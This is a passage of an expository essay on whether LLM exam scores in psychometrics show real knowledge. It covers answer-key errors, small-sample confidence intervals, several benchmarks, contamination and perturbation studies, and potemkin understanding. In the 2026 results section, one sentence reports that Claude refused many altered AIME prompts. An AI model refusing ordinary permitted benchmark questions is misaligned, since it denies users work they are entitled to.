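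The scores themselves changed much more clearly. All ten models scored between 0.55 and 0.60 on the full set of virology questions, and between 0.86 and 0.93 on the sound ones. Someone who trusted the original key would have concluded that these models were mediocre at virology, but faults in the exam were the main reason for their low scores.

The audit involves judgement as well. For five of the subjects with many errors, Gema and colleagues compared the verdicts of several annotators on whether each question was faulty. Kappa ranged from 0.64 for human sexuality to 1.0 for formal logic, with 0.67 for virology. So the experts agreed almost perfectly about logic but had some real disagreements elsewhere, and 57% should not be taken as exact. (The team used kappa to assess the "reliability" of the annotations, a use of the word that the quiz's key would mark wrong.)

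If the items on a three-item exam were faulty at MMLU's average rate, the chance that at least one was faulty would be about 18%. One bad key would affect a third of the score, which in this case is the difference between two out of three and full marks. A few bad keys on a long exam usually shift the score by only a few percentage points.

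## How much can three questions show, and what do larger exams add?

According to the printed answer key, o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 each got two of the three measurement items right. Suppose the three items were drawn at random from a very large pool of similar ones. The exact 95% interval for the share of the pool that o1-preview would get right runs from about 9% to 99%, so its score is consistent with almost any share.

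### The arithmetic

Call the unknown share $p$. The chance of at least two right answers out of three is

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

which is 2.5% when $p$ is 0.094. If o1-preview were any weaker than that, two right answers would have been a rare stroke of luck. At the other end, the chance of two or fewer right answers is $1 - p^3$, which is 2.5% when $p$ is 0.992.

A perfect score would still have left a wide interval. A reader who rejects the answer key for the rater item and gives o1-preview full marks gets an interval from 29% to 100%.

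Researchers often use a shortcut instead, in which $\hat{p}$ is the observed share of right answers and $n$ the number of items:

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

For two out of three, this gives a range from 13% to 120%. For three out of three, the range has no width, as if three right answers proved that the model never makes a mistake. The shortcut relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that the average of many independent observations is roughly normally distributed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer et al., 2025) argues against using the CLT for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items, and also points out that items are often related to one another. It recommends better-suited classical methods or Bayesian intervals. If we treat every value of $p$ as equally likely before seeing the results, the Bayesian interval for two out of three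 is 19% to 93%, which is narrower but still not much use.

With more items the shortcut becomes acceptable, and we can turn it round to find how many are needed for a margin of error $d$:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

Estimating a score near 90% to within 5 points takes about 140 items, and a score near 50% takes 385. Comparing two models is harder. If one gets 90% right and the other 85%, each would have to answer nearly 700 items to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or somewhat fewer if both answer the same ones.

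All of these figures assume random sampling, but Zhong and colleagues picked their items as representative examples. An instructor choosing examples for a paper might prefer clear, typical questions, or might want at least one that the model gets wrong. There is no sign that anyone did the latter, but the interval doesn't account for either kind of selection, and adding more items chosen the same way wouldn't fix that. So the interval of 9% to 99%, if anything, understates the uncertainty.

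The Spearman-Brown formula, which the quiz's first item covers, also illustrates the difficulty, because it works for shortening a test as well as for lengthening it. The tests given to o1-preview in *Can OpenAI o1 outperform humans in higher-order cognitive thinking?* (Latif, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) include the Test of Scientific Literacy Skills, which has 28 items and a reported reliability of 0.73. Cut down to three items of the same quality, its reliability would be about 0.22, so 78% of the variance in scores would be error, which is too much for ranking students.

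Yet Zhong and colleagues' comparison of o1-preview with first-year graduate students is a ranking of this kind, and the missing student scores could easily reverse it. If first-year students got each item right 85% of the time, 61% of them would get all three right, and two out of three would be a below-average score.

### One topic out of many

All three quiz items are about reliability, compared with only one of the eleven exam questions in *Selected topics in psychometrics*. The quiz items don't cover validity, factor analysis, item analysis, item response theory, adaptive testing or item bias.

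This would matter less if a model good at one topic were equally good at the rest. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) examined this for psychology in *ConceptPsy*. They define a "concept coverage rate" as the number of concepts a set of questions tests, divided by the number the subject requires. CMMLU, a Chinese benchmark similar to MMLU, has 232 questions on professional psychology, which touch on only 59% of the 84 chapters the team listed for the subject. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early OpenAI chat model, averaged 58% on these questions, but its scores on single chapters ranged from 0% to 100%, with a standard deviation of 34 points.

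Some of that spread is noise. The 232 questions cover about 50 chapters, so each chapter has only four or five, and chance alone would produce a standard deviation of roughly 23 points, enough to account for nearly half the variance.

This objection applies less to a comparison from Zhang and colleagues' own benchmark, which uses hundreds of items. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen1.5, with 14 and 72 billion parameters, had nearly the same average over twelve psychology subjects, 80% and 79%. On psychological statistics, the smaller model scored 67% and the larger one 38%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to weakness in mathematical reasoning. It seems at least as likely that the larger model's answers were misread, since even the 7-billion-parameter version scored 61%.

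Either way, the average doesn't show the difference. Zhang and colleagues list 115 concepts for psychometrics alone. The three quiz items involve perhaps half a dozen of these, or about 5%.

### Asking the same question again

Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, measured how much models' scores change from run to run by giving eight models the same 899 multiple-choice items 20 times. The total scores varied little, and the largest standard deviation for any model was 0.43 percentage points.

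Individual answers vary more from run to run than the total score does, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the total. If the items vary independently, a standard deviation of 0.43 points over 899 items means that about 3% of the answers, or some 30 items, switch between right and wrong from one run to the next. At that rate, a three-item exam would have about a 10% chance of at least one switch, and one switch would move the score by 33 points.

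o1-preview itself gives an example. Latif and colleagues ran the scientific literacy test five times, and the model got the same 27 items right every time. It missed the remaining one, about choosing a graph, in two runs out of five. Anyone who had tested it once on that item would have reported either success or failure with equal confidence.

### Psychology exams with a measurement part

ConceptPsy comes closest to a large measurement exam with its own score. Eight graduate students spent a month collecting 1,383 concepts from the requirements of China's postgraduate entrance examination. GPT-4 wrote four multiple-choice questions for each concept, and psychologists reviewed them and kept 4,573. Of these, 368 cover psychometrics and 311 cover psychological statistics.

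The psychometrics part covers more topics than the quiz, but unevenly. Its largest chapter, with 129 items, is about commonly used psychological tests. Classical test theory has 91 items, and no chapter is named for item response theory. A model could therefore do well partly by knowing facts about well-known questionnaires.

Of the 16 models in the main comparison, GPT-4 did best on psychometrics, with 80%. Yi-34B-Chat, a Chinese model, got 78%, and the weakest model got 51%. These scores date from 2024, and the models are now obsolete. All 16 did worse on psychometrics than on psychology as a whole. The human expert did too, so the items may simply be harder, and the models' lower scores don't necessarily support Zhong and colleagues' idea that models have seen too little text about the field.

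That expert was one professional counselor, who answered 50 items from each subject and got 75% on psychometrics. (These figures don't quite match, since 75% of 50 is 37.5.) The 95% interval for that score is roughly 60% to 85%, which includes GPT-4's 80%. A counselor is also not a psychometrician. Ten non-experts, who divided the subjects among themselves, got 30% on psychometrics, where guessing would give 25%. The items therefore require some training, but we can't tell from this comparison how GPT-4 would have ranked among measurement students.

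GPT-4's authorship is a further problem. The reviewers could correct its answers, but if they missed a mistake, the key would contain GPT-4's error and GPT-4 would gain marks for repeating it. When Zhang and colleagues had another model reword the questions, scores fell only slightly. However, they report this check only for four models other than GPT-4, and rewording a question leaves any error in its key.

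*CPsyExam* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) avoided the problem by collecting about 22,000 questions from Chinese examination materials, including many mock exams. Of these, 950 belong to the subject Psychological Statistics and Measurement. The benchmark uses a sample of about 4,100 questions from all 39 subjects, on which GPT-4 had the highest average score, 67%. The paper shows results by subject only in a bar chart, and this subject combines measurement with statistics, so there is no separate score for measurement.

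Their results still help in interpreting the quiz, because they separate questions with one right answer from questions with several. GPT-4 got 77% on knowledge questions with one right answer, but 11% on those with several, where it had to find exactly the right combination. With four options and at least two of them correct, a blind guess would succeed one time in eleven, or 9%. After seeing five worked examples, GPT-4 rose to 44% on the questions with several right answers but only to 79% on the others, so much of its trouble must have been with the format.

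The same may be true of the rater item, the quiz's only choose-all-that-apply question. Zhong and colleagues blamed the topic for o1-preview's mistake, but one item is not enough to separate the effect of the topic from that of the format.

Zhao and colleagues prompted one small model to answer CPsyExam as an expert, as a psychology student and as an ordinary person, and it scored 43%, 39% and 38%. They take this as evidence that the benchmark distinguishes levels of psychological knowledge. But no people took the exam, the model had the same knowledge under all three prompts, and the gap between student and ordinary person is under one point, which could be chance.

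They also had counselors grade three models' written answers to 20 questions, and report a correlation of 0.98 between the counselors' grades and GPT-4's. The three models' average grades also give a correlation of 0.98, so the reported figure may be based on only three data points. With three data points, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about one time in nine. GPT-4 also graded all three models 2 to 3 points higher than the counselors did, a difference that a correlation doesn't reflect.

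### Teacher exams and SuperGPQA

Lelièvre and colleagues took their 899 items from exams that Chile's education ministry uses to decide teachers' promotion, which cover assessment among other areas. In one item, the aim is for preschool children to communicate basic properties of natural things, and the test taker has to pick the behavior that would show they can. The right answer is a girl who rubs some seeds in her hands and says "Prickly", not a boy who draws stones of different sizes. This is a small exercise in validity, since the test taker has to decide what would be evidence of the construct.

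The 97 models scored between 28% and 89%, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at the top. The published breakdown is by school subject, so it has no separate score for assessment.

Lelièvre and colleagues estimate that teachers score about 50%. They had results from more than 25,000 teachers but only for whole exam papers, so they gave each item the average score of the paper it came from. Those papers also test knowledge of the school subject, which makes the estimate rough. The selection of items also favored the models. The team removed about 10% of the original items, which most of 36 models had failed, after finding flaws in them. Removing flawed items is reasonable, but the teachers had sat exams that included them. Even if Gemini had got all the removed items wrong, it would have scored about 80%, so the gap is too large for their removal to explain.

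*SuperGPQA* (2025) is the largest of these exams, with 26,529 items in 285 graduate subfields, but it has no subfield for measurement. The closest heading is education, which has 484 items. Of these, 87 are on psychology, and the rest cover topics such as preschool education and sports science. Only about two of the 484 require calculation, so even a high score would be little evidence that a model could calculate a standard error of measurement.

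The best score on education in early 2025 was 61%, by DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model related to the one that took the quiz. DeepSeek-R1 got 55% and the full version of o1 got 53%. These scores are much lower than the ones from Chile, but the items have about ten options each instead of four. The developers also used models' answers to weed out easy questions, so the scores don't estimate how much of the subject a model knows.

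| Exam | Items | Part nearest to measurement | Best model score | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptPsy | 4,573 | 368 on psychometrics | 80% on that part (GPT-4) | one counselor 75%, non-experts 30% |
| CPsyExam | about 4,100 used | statistics and measurement combined | 67% overall (GPT-4) | none |
| Pedagogy Benchmark | 899 | assessment, not scored separately | 89% overall (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | teachers about 50%, estimated |
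| *SuperGPQA* | 26,529 | 484 on education | 61% on education (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) | none in the main results |

### Comparing o1-preview with people

Two studies compared o1-preview's scores with those of people on tests of what educators call higher-order thinking. The human scores come from earlier publications, so the people and the model did not take the tests under the same conditions.

Latif and colleagues' seven-part comparison includes a data-literacy test for trainee teachers that overlaps with measurement theory, since one part includes knowledge of statistics and psychometrics. Over ten trials, o1-preview averaged 8.60 out of 9 on that part, while a group of 89 trainee teachers in southern Germany had averaged 3.28 before a course on the subject and 4.17 after it. This is much better evidence than the quiz that o1-preview knew more than some relevant group of people. However, the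 trainees were not measurement students, and the paper describes 11 items in that part but reports scores out of 9 without explaining the difference.

On a second data-literacy test, o1-preview correctly answered all 9 items on basic analysis, which were mostly about averages and variability. A group of 170 education students in Canada averaged 5.38 on these items.

The results for critical thinking depend heavily on the instructions. In the Ennis-Weir test, people read a letter to a newspaper and write an essay judging its arguments. o1-preview scored 20 out of 29 with plain instructions, 26 when told to answer as a college student, and 27 when told to answer as a graduate student. Latif and colleagues averaged these three scores. The postgraduates in the comparison averaged 18.39, with a standard deviation of 6.59. If their scores were roughly normal, o1-preview would be ahead of about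 60% of them with the plain instructions and about 90% with the best instructions.

The choice of human group matters as much. In the earlier *A Systematic Assessment of OpenAI o1-Preview for Higher Order Thinking in Education*, Latif, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used the same test and concluded that o1-preview was slightly worse than people. They compared its 81% with the 88% scored by a group of trainee teachers who had just had special training. The model's score was higher than the 15% those teachers averaged before the training, and higher than the 71% a group of medical-school English learners averaged after their own course.

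The earlier study shares the quiz's main weakness, which is too few questions. To test computational thinking, the team took two items from each of two 13-item tests. o1-preview got three of the four right, which the team scaled up to 9.75 out of 13 and described as significantly better than the undergraduates' 8.03. The exact 95% confidence interval for three out of four is 19% to 99%, or about 2.5 to 12.9 on the team's scale. The model answered the missed item correctly on a second try, but the team scored its first answer.

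The earlier study gave o1-preview six items from an algorithmic thinking test. It got all six right, for a reported score of 25 out of 25, while mathematics students had averaged 21.2. A student who gets items right at that average rate has a 37% chance of a perfect score on any six. In this case, the later study supported the small-sample result: o1-preview took a 20-item version five times without a mistake, while mathematics students averaged 15.7.

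Some of the largest differences may have little to do with thinking. In one systems-thinking test, people read about a shrinking lake in Iran and explain what happened, and scorers count the variables, causal links and feedback loops in each explanation. o1-preview scored 46 in the later study, against 20 for 155 undergraduates. A model that easily writes long answers has an advantage when every extra variable earns a point. In the earlier study, the team also compared o1-preview's score of 45.5 with an average of 14 for graduate students, whose scores were capped at 10 on each count. With the same cap, o1-preview would have scored 23.

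### Do such exams still separate models?

The leading models had similar scores on the teacher exams in June 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88.8%, OpenAI's o3 87.9% and Claude Opus 4 87.4%, each with a margin of error of about 2 points. Lelièvre and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the order of the top models. Cheaper models were catching up fast, and the best score available at ten cents per million input tokens rose from 50% in April 2024 to 82% in June 2025.

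Models have improved a great deal since then, so these items probably no longer separate the best ones, though they may still help in choosing a small model that runs on a phone. *SuperGPQA* left more room for improvement, with a top overall score of 62% in early 2025. The psychometrics part of ConceptPsy fell between the two, since GPT-4 missed a fifth of it, but GPT-4 is several generations old.

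Faulty questions also start to dominate the results near the top of the scale. If about 6.5% of an exam's questions are faulty, as Gema and colleagues estimated for MMLU, a model that knows the subject perfectly might score 94%, and one that has learned the answer key's mistakes could score higher. In item analysis, a question that every test taker gets right has no discriminating power, however well written it is. An exam made up of such questions can confirm that all the models pass, but it can't rank them.

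## Does a right answer show reasoning or recall?

o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 both answered 0.82 to the question about the longer test, and both showed working that leads there. The working doesn't settle how they got the answer. Textbooks print worked solutions, so a model that had learned one by heart could produce the steps along with the number.

A model can get an item right without working it out if the item was in its training data, which researchers call contamination. This can also happen if the training data included a near-copy with different names or numbers, or if the answer options contain clues.

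*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) reserves the word "memorization" for reproducing earlier text almost word for word, which usually works only while the question stays nearly the same. It also warns against treating every correct recall as memorization. That warning seems right for this quiz, because anyone who answers the Spearman-Brown item has to recall the formula, and students are expected to know it. Following the steps of a familiar solution with new numbers is also more than repetition, and is roughly what a first-year quiz tests.

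*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition of logical reasoning: using logical steps to reach a "novel" goal. By that standard, the quiz can't show much reasoning in anybody, since a student who has done the homework has already solved something very similar.

### Had the models seen the items?

o1-preview came out in the same month as Zhong and colleagues' paper, so the paper can't have been in its training data. The quizzes are older, and nobody outside the course can easily tell whether copies of them were online.

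Whether a model has seen the exact questions may hardly matter for the two calculations, because it could have been trained on near-copies. The Spearman-Brown formula dates from 1910, and doubling a test is the usual textbook exercise on it. Kelly's item closely resembles Harvill's worked example.

Models trained after September 2024 may have had the questions, the keys and o1-preview's answers in their training data, since all three have been public since then. Gu and colleagues printed the items again in April 2025. Zhong and colleagues describe their collection as resistant to memorization, but they also announce that they will release it to the public. Their description may fit open-ended tasks such as planning an art lesson, which have no single answer to memorize, but it doesn't fit a question with a fixed answer such as 0.82.

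In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 38.2% took items from human exams or other existing sources. They recommend writing new items, partly because old ones are more likely to be in the training data. They also point out that calculator-free exams use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so success on those exams doesn't predict success with awkward numbers. The quiz has this weakness too, because it uses a doubled test and an SEM of 2.

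The rater item's answer key, ICC and coefficient alpha, is unusual enough that a model reciting the quiz from memory would stand out, but neither model gave that answer. R1 came out in January 2025 and could in principle have been trained on the paper, so its "wrong" answer is mild evidence that it hadn't memorized this page. This doesn't show whether either model had memorized near-copies of the other two items. Later models will be harder to judge, because one that answers "ICC and alpha" might have memorized the key or might have learned the textbook's definitions.

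In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) list the usual ways outsiders check for contamination, which are comparing release dates, searching the web, and prompting the model to reveal what it has memorized. They consider all of these limited, because companies keep updating their models and items leak indirectly. Without the training data, nobody can say whether an item was in it, how often, or in what form. Even the data wouldn't fully settle whether a right answer came from reasoning or recall, since a model may be able to solve a problem it has also seen.

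### What the options give away

Kelly's item shows how much answer options can reveal. Three of its four ranges are centered on 28, so 28 is probably the observed score. Those three extend 2, 4 and 6 points to either side, which suggests an SEM of 2. Since 95% is the most common confidence level, a reader who knows the subject can guess the missing question and choose 24–32. A reader who knows no statistics might also choose it, by discarding the range with a different center and taking the middle-sized one of the other three.

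In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) showed 12 models the answer options without the questions, using 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks. All the models scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 56% on ARC, a set of school science questions where guessing would give about 25%.

Some of this success came from shallow tricks. One question asked which of four things could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the correct answer, the car engine, because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. The trick stopped working when the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove.

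More often, though, the models' written reasoning showed them recalling facts, discarding false statements or guessing the missing question. On ARC, when a model guessed at the question before choosing an option, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time if it chose correctly and 9% if it chose wrongly. Balepur and colleagues can't rule out that some of the items had leaked, but they argue that a good score without the question doesn't always mean that the item is bad or the model cheated. A model would need to know about measurement to reconstruct Kelly's question from four ranges.

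The open-ended item about the longer test has no answer options for a model to exploit. On the rater item, a shortcut would have led to the wrong answer. Coefficient alpha stands out among the options because people mostly use it for test items, but a model that simply excluded it would give o1-preview's answer, which is wrong according to the answer key.

### Changing the names and numbers

In a perturbation test, researchers alter the items so that recall alone no longer gives the answer. According to *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), a model that relies on memory will tend to repeat the old answer when a small edit changes a question's meaning, while a model that reasons should adapt. The paper adds that when an edit changes only the wording, a reasoning model should still succeed, but a memorizing one may fail.

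The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell ran some early re-tests of this kind in 2023, after news reports that ChatGPT had passed graduate exams. She took an MBA course question that ChatGPT had answered very well, moved the same problem to a new setting, and got a wrong answer. Her results were a useful warning about the headlines, but she tested only a handful of questions, on a model that is now long obsolete.

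Mirzadeh and colleagues did this on a much larger scale, with 25 models. They made templates from 100 problems in GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. From each template they generated 50 versions with new names and numbers but the same solution steps. In further versions they added conditions that made the problem longer, or a remark that sounded relevant but wasn't.

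| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two conditions added | Irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models don't reason formally but imitate solution steps from their training data. This is at least plausible for the smaller models, but the results for o1-preview, the model that took the quiz, suggest otherwise. Changing the names and numbers lowered its score by only 3.3 points, and adding two conditions didn't lower it. Its original score was 96 out of 100, with an exact 95% interval of about 90% to 99%, so the loss could easily be chance.

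Irrelevant remarks did lead o1-preview into errors. In one problem, a shopper buys school supplies at stated prices, and the question asks what he should pay now but mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The stated prices are the current ones, so he owes $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. This isn't clearly a failure to reason. The model's steps would be sensible if every number in an exam question were there for a purpose, as pupils often assume.

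### Were the new versions harder?

A drop in scores on altered items is evidence of recall only if those items are as difficult as the originals. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the versions with new names and numbers contain larger numbers than the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues had noticed more three-digit answers in these versions, but thought the difference too small to matter.

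Długosz and colleagues re-tested 20 of the 25 models. Their statistical analysis accounted for some of the 100 problems being harder than others and for the 50 versions of each problem not being independent. In this analysis, only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change, and four of those changes were no longer significant after also accounting for the size of the numbers.

The researchers also varied the instructions. One small model, Microsoft's Phi-2, no longer had trouble with the new versions when it could write a short program to do the arithmetic, which suggests that it had the right method but calculated badly. For all but two of the models, the researchers found a better explanation than patterns learned from the training data.

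With only 100 original problems, a real but modest loss can fail to reach significance, so the other 12 models may have real losses too. All 20 models are small, with under 30 billion parameters, and o1-preview wasn't among them. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that their results are not significant if one also treats the score on the original problems as uncertain, which seems the more natural way to treat a score on 100 questions.

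### Removing the right option

Changing the numbers doesn't work for a question without numbers, like the rater item. Sánchez Salido and colleagues use a method that suits almost any multiple-choice question. They replace the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then becomes the correct choice.

They applied this method to over 13,000 questions from MMLU and 950 from Spanish university entrance exams. On MMLU, the models lost an average of 57% of their original score. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best model tested, fell from 89% to 65% in English, and GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 66% to 9%.

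The entrance exams give the most informative result because their questions had never been public. The average loss on them was still 50%. Models can't have memorized those questions, so most of the loss must have a cause other than memorization. The loss on the other exam was 57%. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that contamination may explain part of the difference, but the two exams also differ in subject and difficulty.

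One likely cause is that the model may have learned to avoid "none of the others", which is often an option on real exams but seldom the right one. GPT-3.5-Turbo's 9% is far below what random guessing would give, so not knowing the answers wouldn't be enough to explain it.

The method is also an imperfect test of recall. Someone who has memorized that the answer to a question is "reassurance" can see that it is missing and choose "none of the others". The altered question also requires the test taker to be sure that three options are wrong, whereas the original only required finding the best of four.

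In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the researchers sampled 100 medical questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked every altered question and confirmed that the new option was correct in 68, which the researchers kept. The other questions may have been unusable because another option became defensible once the best one was gone. Sánchez Salido and colleagues kept about 95% of their entrance-exam questions, and it would be surprising if all of those were sound.

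On the 68 checked questions, DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 right to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama 3.3 70B, which isn't a reasoning model, from 55 to 29. Bedi and colleagues conclude that all the models rely on patterns to some degree. The difference between R1's loss and Llama's is too large to be chance, and it fits the idea that training in step-by-step reasoning helps. It is much less certain that R1's loss of six questions is more than chance. The paper's confidence intervals don't help settle this, because they are all multiples of 1/74 and so seem to come from a different set of questions.

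### Results from 2026

More recent tests give a mixed picture, which depends on the model and on the kind of change:

- *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 changes of text and formatting to problems from the AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. The leading models mostly coped, apart from Claude, which refused many of the altered prompts. Reasoning models with downloadable weights lost up to 54% on average. A refusal lowers the score, but it isn't evidence that a model memorized anything.
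- *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) returns to the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic, with seven kinds of change at increasing strength. Only GPT-4o mini collapsed when the problem came with distracting context.
- Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, changed only the numbers and kept them small. Three models, including a 70-billion-parameter relative of DeepSeek-R1, lost between 12 and 26 points on GSM8K. On two sets of simpler problems, most scores stayed near or above 98%.

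The losses that Barker and colleagues found are surprisingly large, given that o1-preview lost about 3 points on similar changes in 2024. The way they made the items may explain part of the difference. A language model chose which phrases to change, and automatic checks filtered the results. If the model changes "two people each" in one sentence but misses the same number in the next, the new question no longer matches its answer. The researchers designed checks against such errors, but they say the checks don't prove the versions equivalent. Longer problems leave more room for these errors, which could be one reason the losses were concentrated in GSM8K.

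*MemoReason* (2026) has a better control for difficulty. It tests models on questions about a document, before and after replacing real names and other entities with fictitious ones. The replacement changes the correct answer to some questions but not others. If the fictitious documents were simply harder to read, scores should fall on both kinds. All nine models did significantly worse on reasoning questions whose answer changed, but only three did on those whose answer stayed the same. This suggests that models' memory of the real facts affects their answers even when the document contains everything they need.

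### Three changes to the quiz's first item

Nobody appears to have published a perturbation test of the measurement items, but one would be easy to make. The original question is what happens when the makers of a 10-item test with a reliability of 0.70 add 10 more items of equal quality.

Suppose they remove five questions instead. The test is now half as long, so $k = 1/2$ in the Spearman-Brown formula:

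$$r_{\text{new}} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.70}{1 - 0.5 \times 0.70} = \frac{0.35}{0.65} \approx 0.54$$

A wrong answer would help identify the model's mistake. A model that answered 0.82 would be repeating the original answer, or at least doubling the test length as in the original question. One that answered 0.35 would be treating reliability as proportional to length. One that set $k$ to 5, the number of questions removed, would get 0.92 without ruling it out, even though removing questions at random can't make a test more reliable.

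A different change is to ask how many questions the test needs to reach a reliability of 0.90. This requires solving the formula for $k$:

$$k = \frac{0.90 \times (1 - 0.70)}{0.70 \times (1 - 0.90)} = \frac{0.27}{0.07} \approx 3.86$$

That makes 38.6 questions, so the test needs 39. An answer of 38 would be a rounding error, since 38 questions give a reliability just under 0.90. An answer of 29 would come from misreading the question and giving the number of questions to add instead of the total. An answer of 26 or 27 would be a more serious error, because it would suggest that the model calculated the 0.12 gain in reliability from the first ten extra questions and applied the same gain to the next ten.

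Making the new questions worse than the old ones is the hardest change to handle by habit. The formula assumes equal quality, so it no longer applies, and the item doesn't contain enough information for an answer. Suppose the new set of ten measures the same thing as the old set and has the same variance, but has a reliability of only 0.30. With both variances scaled to 1, the true part of the combined score has a variance of $0.70 + 0.30 + 2\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.30} \approx 1.92$, and the error part has a variance of $0.30 + 0.70 = 1$. The reliability of the longer test is 1.92/2.92, or about 0.66, which is lower than the original 0.70. If the new questions had a reliability of 0.50, it would be about 0.75.

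A model that answered 0.82 to this version would be applying the formula without checking its condition. "Somewhat less than 0.82" would be better, but the longer test could be less reliable than the short one. The best answer is that the longer test's reliability can't be determined without knowing more about the new questions.

Even here, a failure would need careful interpretation. Exam questions nearly always have an answer, so a model might give 0.82 for the same reason that o1-preview took 10% off the school supplies. A tester could check by supplying the missing figures and asking again. If the model then reached 0.66, it would know how to handle unequal questions, and its earlier mistake would have been to assume that the question was answerable. If it still gave 0.82, it would probably be relying on a familiar solution.

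Since o1-preview held up well on altered school problems, today's leading models would probably get all of these right. That would rule out recall of the printed answer, but the models could still be following a well-practised procedure, since reversing the formula is also a textbook exercise.

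## Does a right answer show that the model understands the concept?

A student who can work backwards with the Spearman-Brown formula would normally get credit for understanding it, even if she had practised that exercise. Teachers give this credit because, in their experience, few students can solve such a problem without knowing what happens to reliability when a test gets longer. Nobody has comparable experience with language models, so it isn't obvious that a model deserves the same credit for the same answer.

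### Why a few questions are enough for people

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a few orderly ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two poems are enough to expose the mistake. Kelly's item relies on this too, because its wrong options match particular mistakes.

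The formal version starts with $\mathcal{X}$, the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function $f$ that labels each string as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is $f^*$. The set $\mathcal{F}_h$ contains every interpretation a human might hold, so all its members except $f^*$ are human misunderstandings.

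A keystone set $S$ is a minimal set of strings that only a person with the correct interpretation gets entirely right:

$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

Let $\mathcal{F}_l$ be the set of interpretations that a language model might hold. If $\mathcal{F}_l = \mathcal{F}_h$, the same implication holds for models, and an exam built from keystones tests their understanding as well as it tests ours. If models can misunderstand in ways that humans don't, one of those misunderstandings might agree with $f^*$ on everything in $S$ and differ from it elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, elaborate facades with nothing behind them.

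Suppose, for example, that students misunderstand the formula in the quiz's first item in only two ways: they take $k$ to be the number of added questions, which gives 0.96, or they think that length makes no difference, which gives 0.70. The item exposes both mistakes, so it is a keystone for these students. However, a model could handle longer tests correctly but predict that shortening a test makes it more reliable too. It would answer 0.82 and pass, and an examiner who knew only these students would not think to ask about shorter tests.

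Mancoridis and colleagues also write that benchmarks are valid "only" if models misunderstand as people do, but their argument shows that this condition is sufficient, and it is not necessary. A keystone set works for models as long as every misunderstanding a model might have, however strange, would make it get at least one string in the set wrong. An exam might catch a mistake very unlike a human one by luck, or because someone added a question aimed at it.

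Exam scores still have some value under this argument. As Mancoridis and colleagues say, a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on other questions of the same kind. The argument raises doubt about whether the model can use the concept for anything else.

### Defining a concept and using it

To find out whether models have potemkin understanding, the team chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as slant rhyme, 9 ideas from game theory, such as Pareto optimality, and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. They treated a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models defined every concept, and by the researchers' own grading 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The team then looked at how well each model used the concepts it had defined correctly, in three tasks:

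- **Classification.** The model had to decide whether something was an example of the concept. For literature and game theory there were five true and five false examples of each concept. For the biases, the team took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three experts judged whether each post showed a given bias, with the majority deciding.
- **Generation.** The model had to produce an example that met extra conditions. A literary example might have to involve friendship, use dialogue and include the word "gravity".
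- **Editing.** The model had to change something so that it became an example or stopped being one, for instance by supplying the missing part of a haiku.

The table shows the share of wrong answers. The last column comes from a separate test in which a model wrote an example or non-example of a concept, then judged in a fresh conversation whether its own text was an example.

| Model | Classification | Generation | Editing | Contradicted itself |
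|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 5% |
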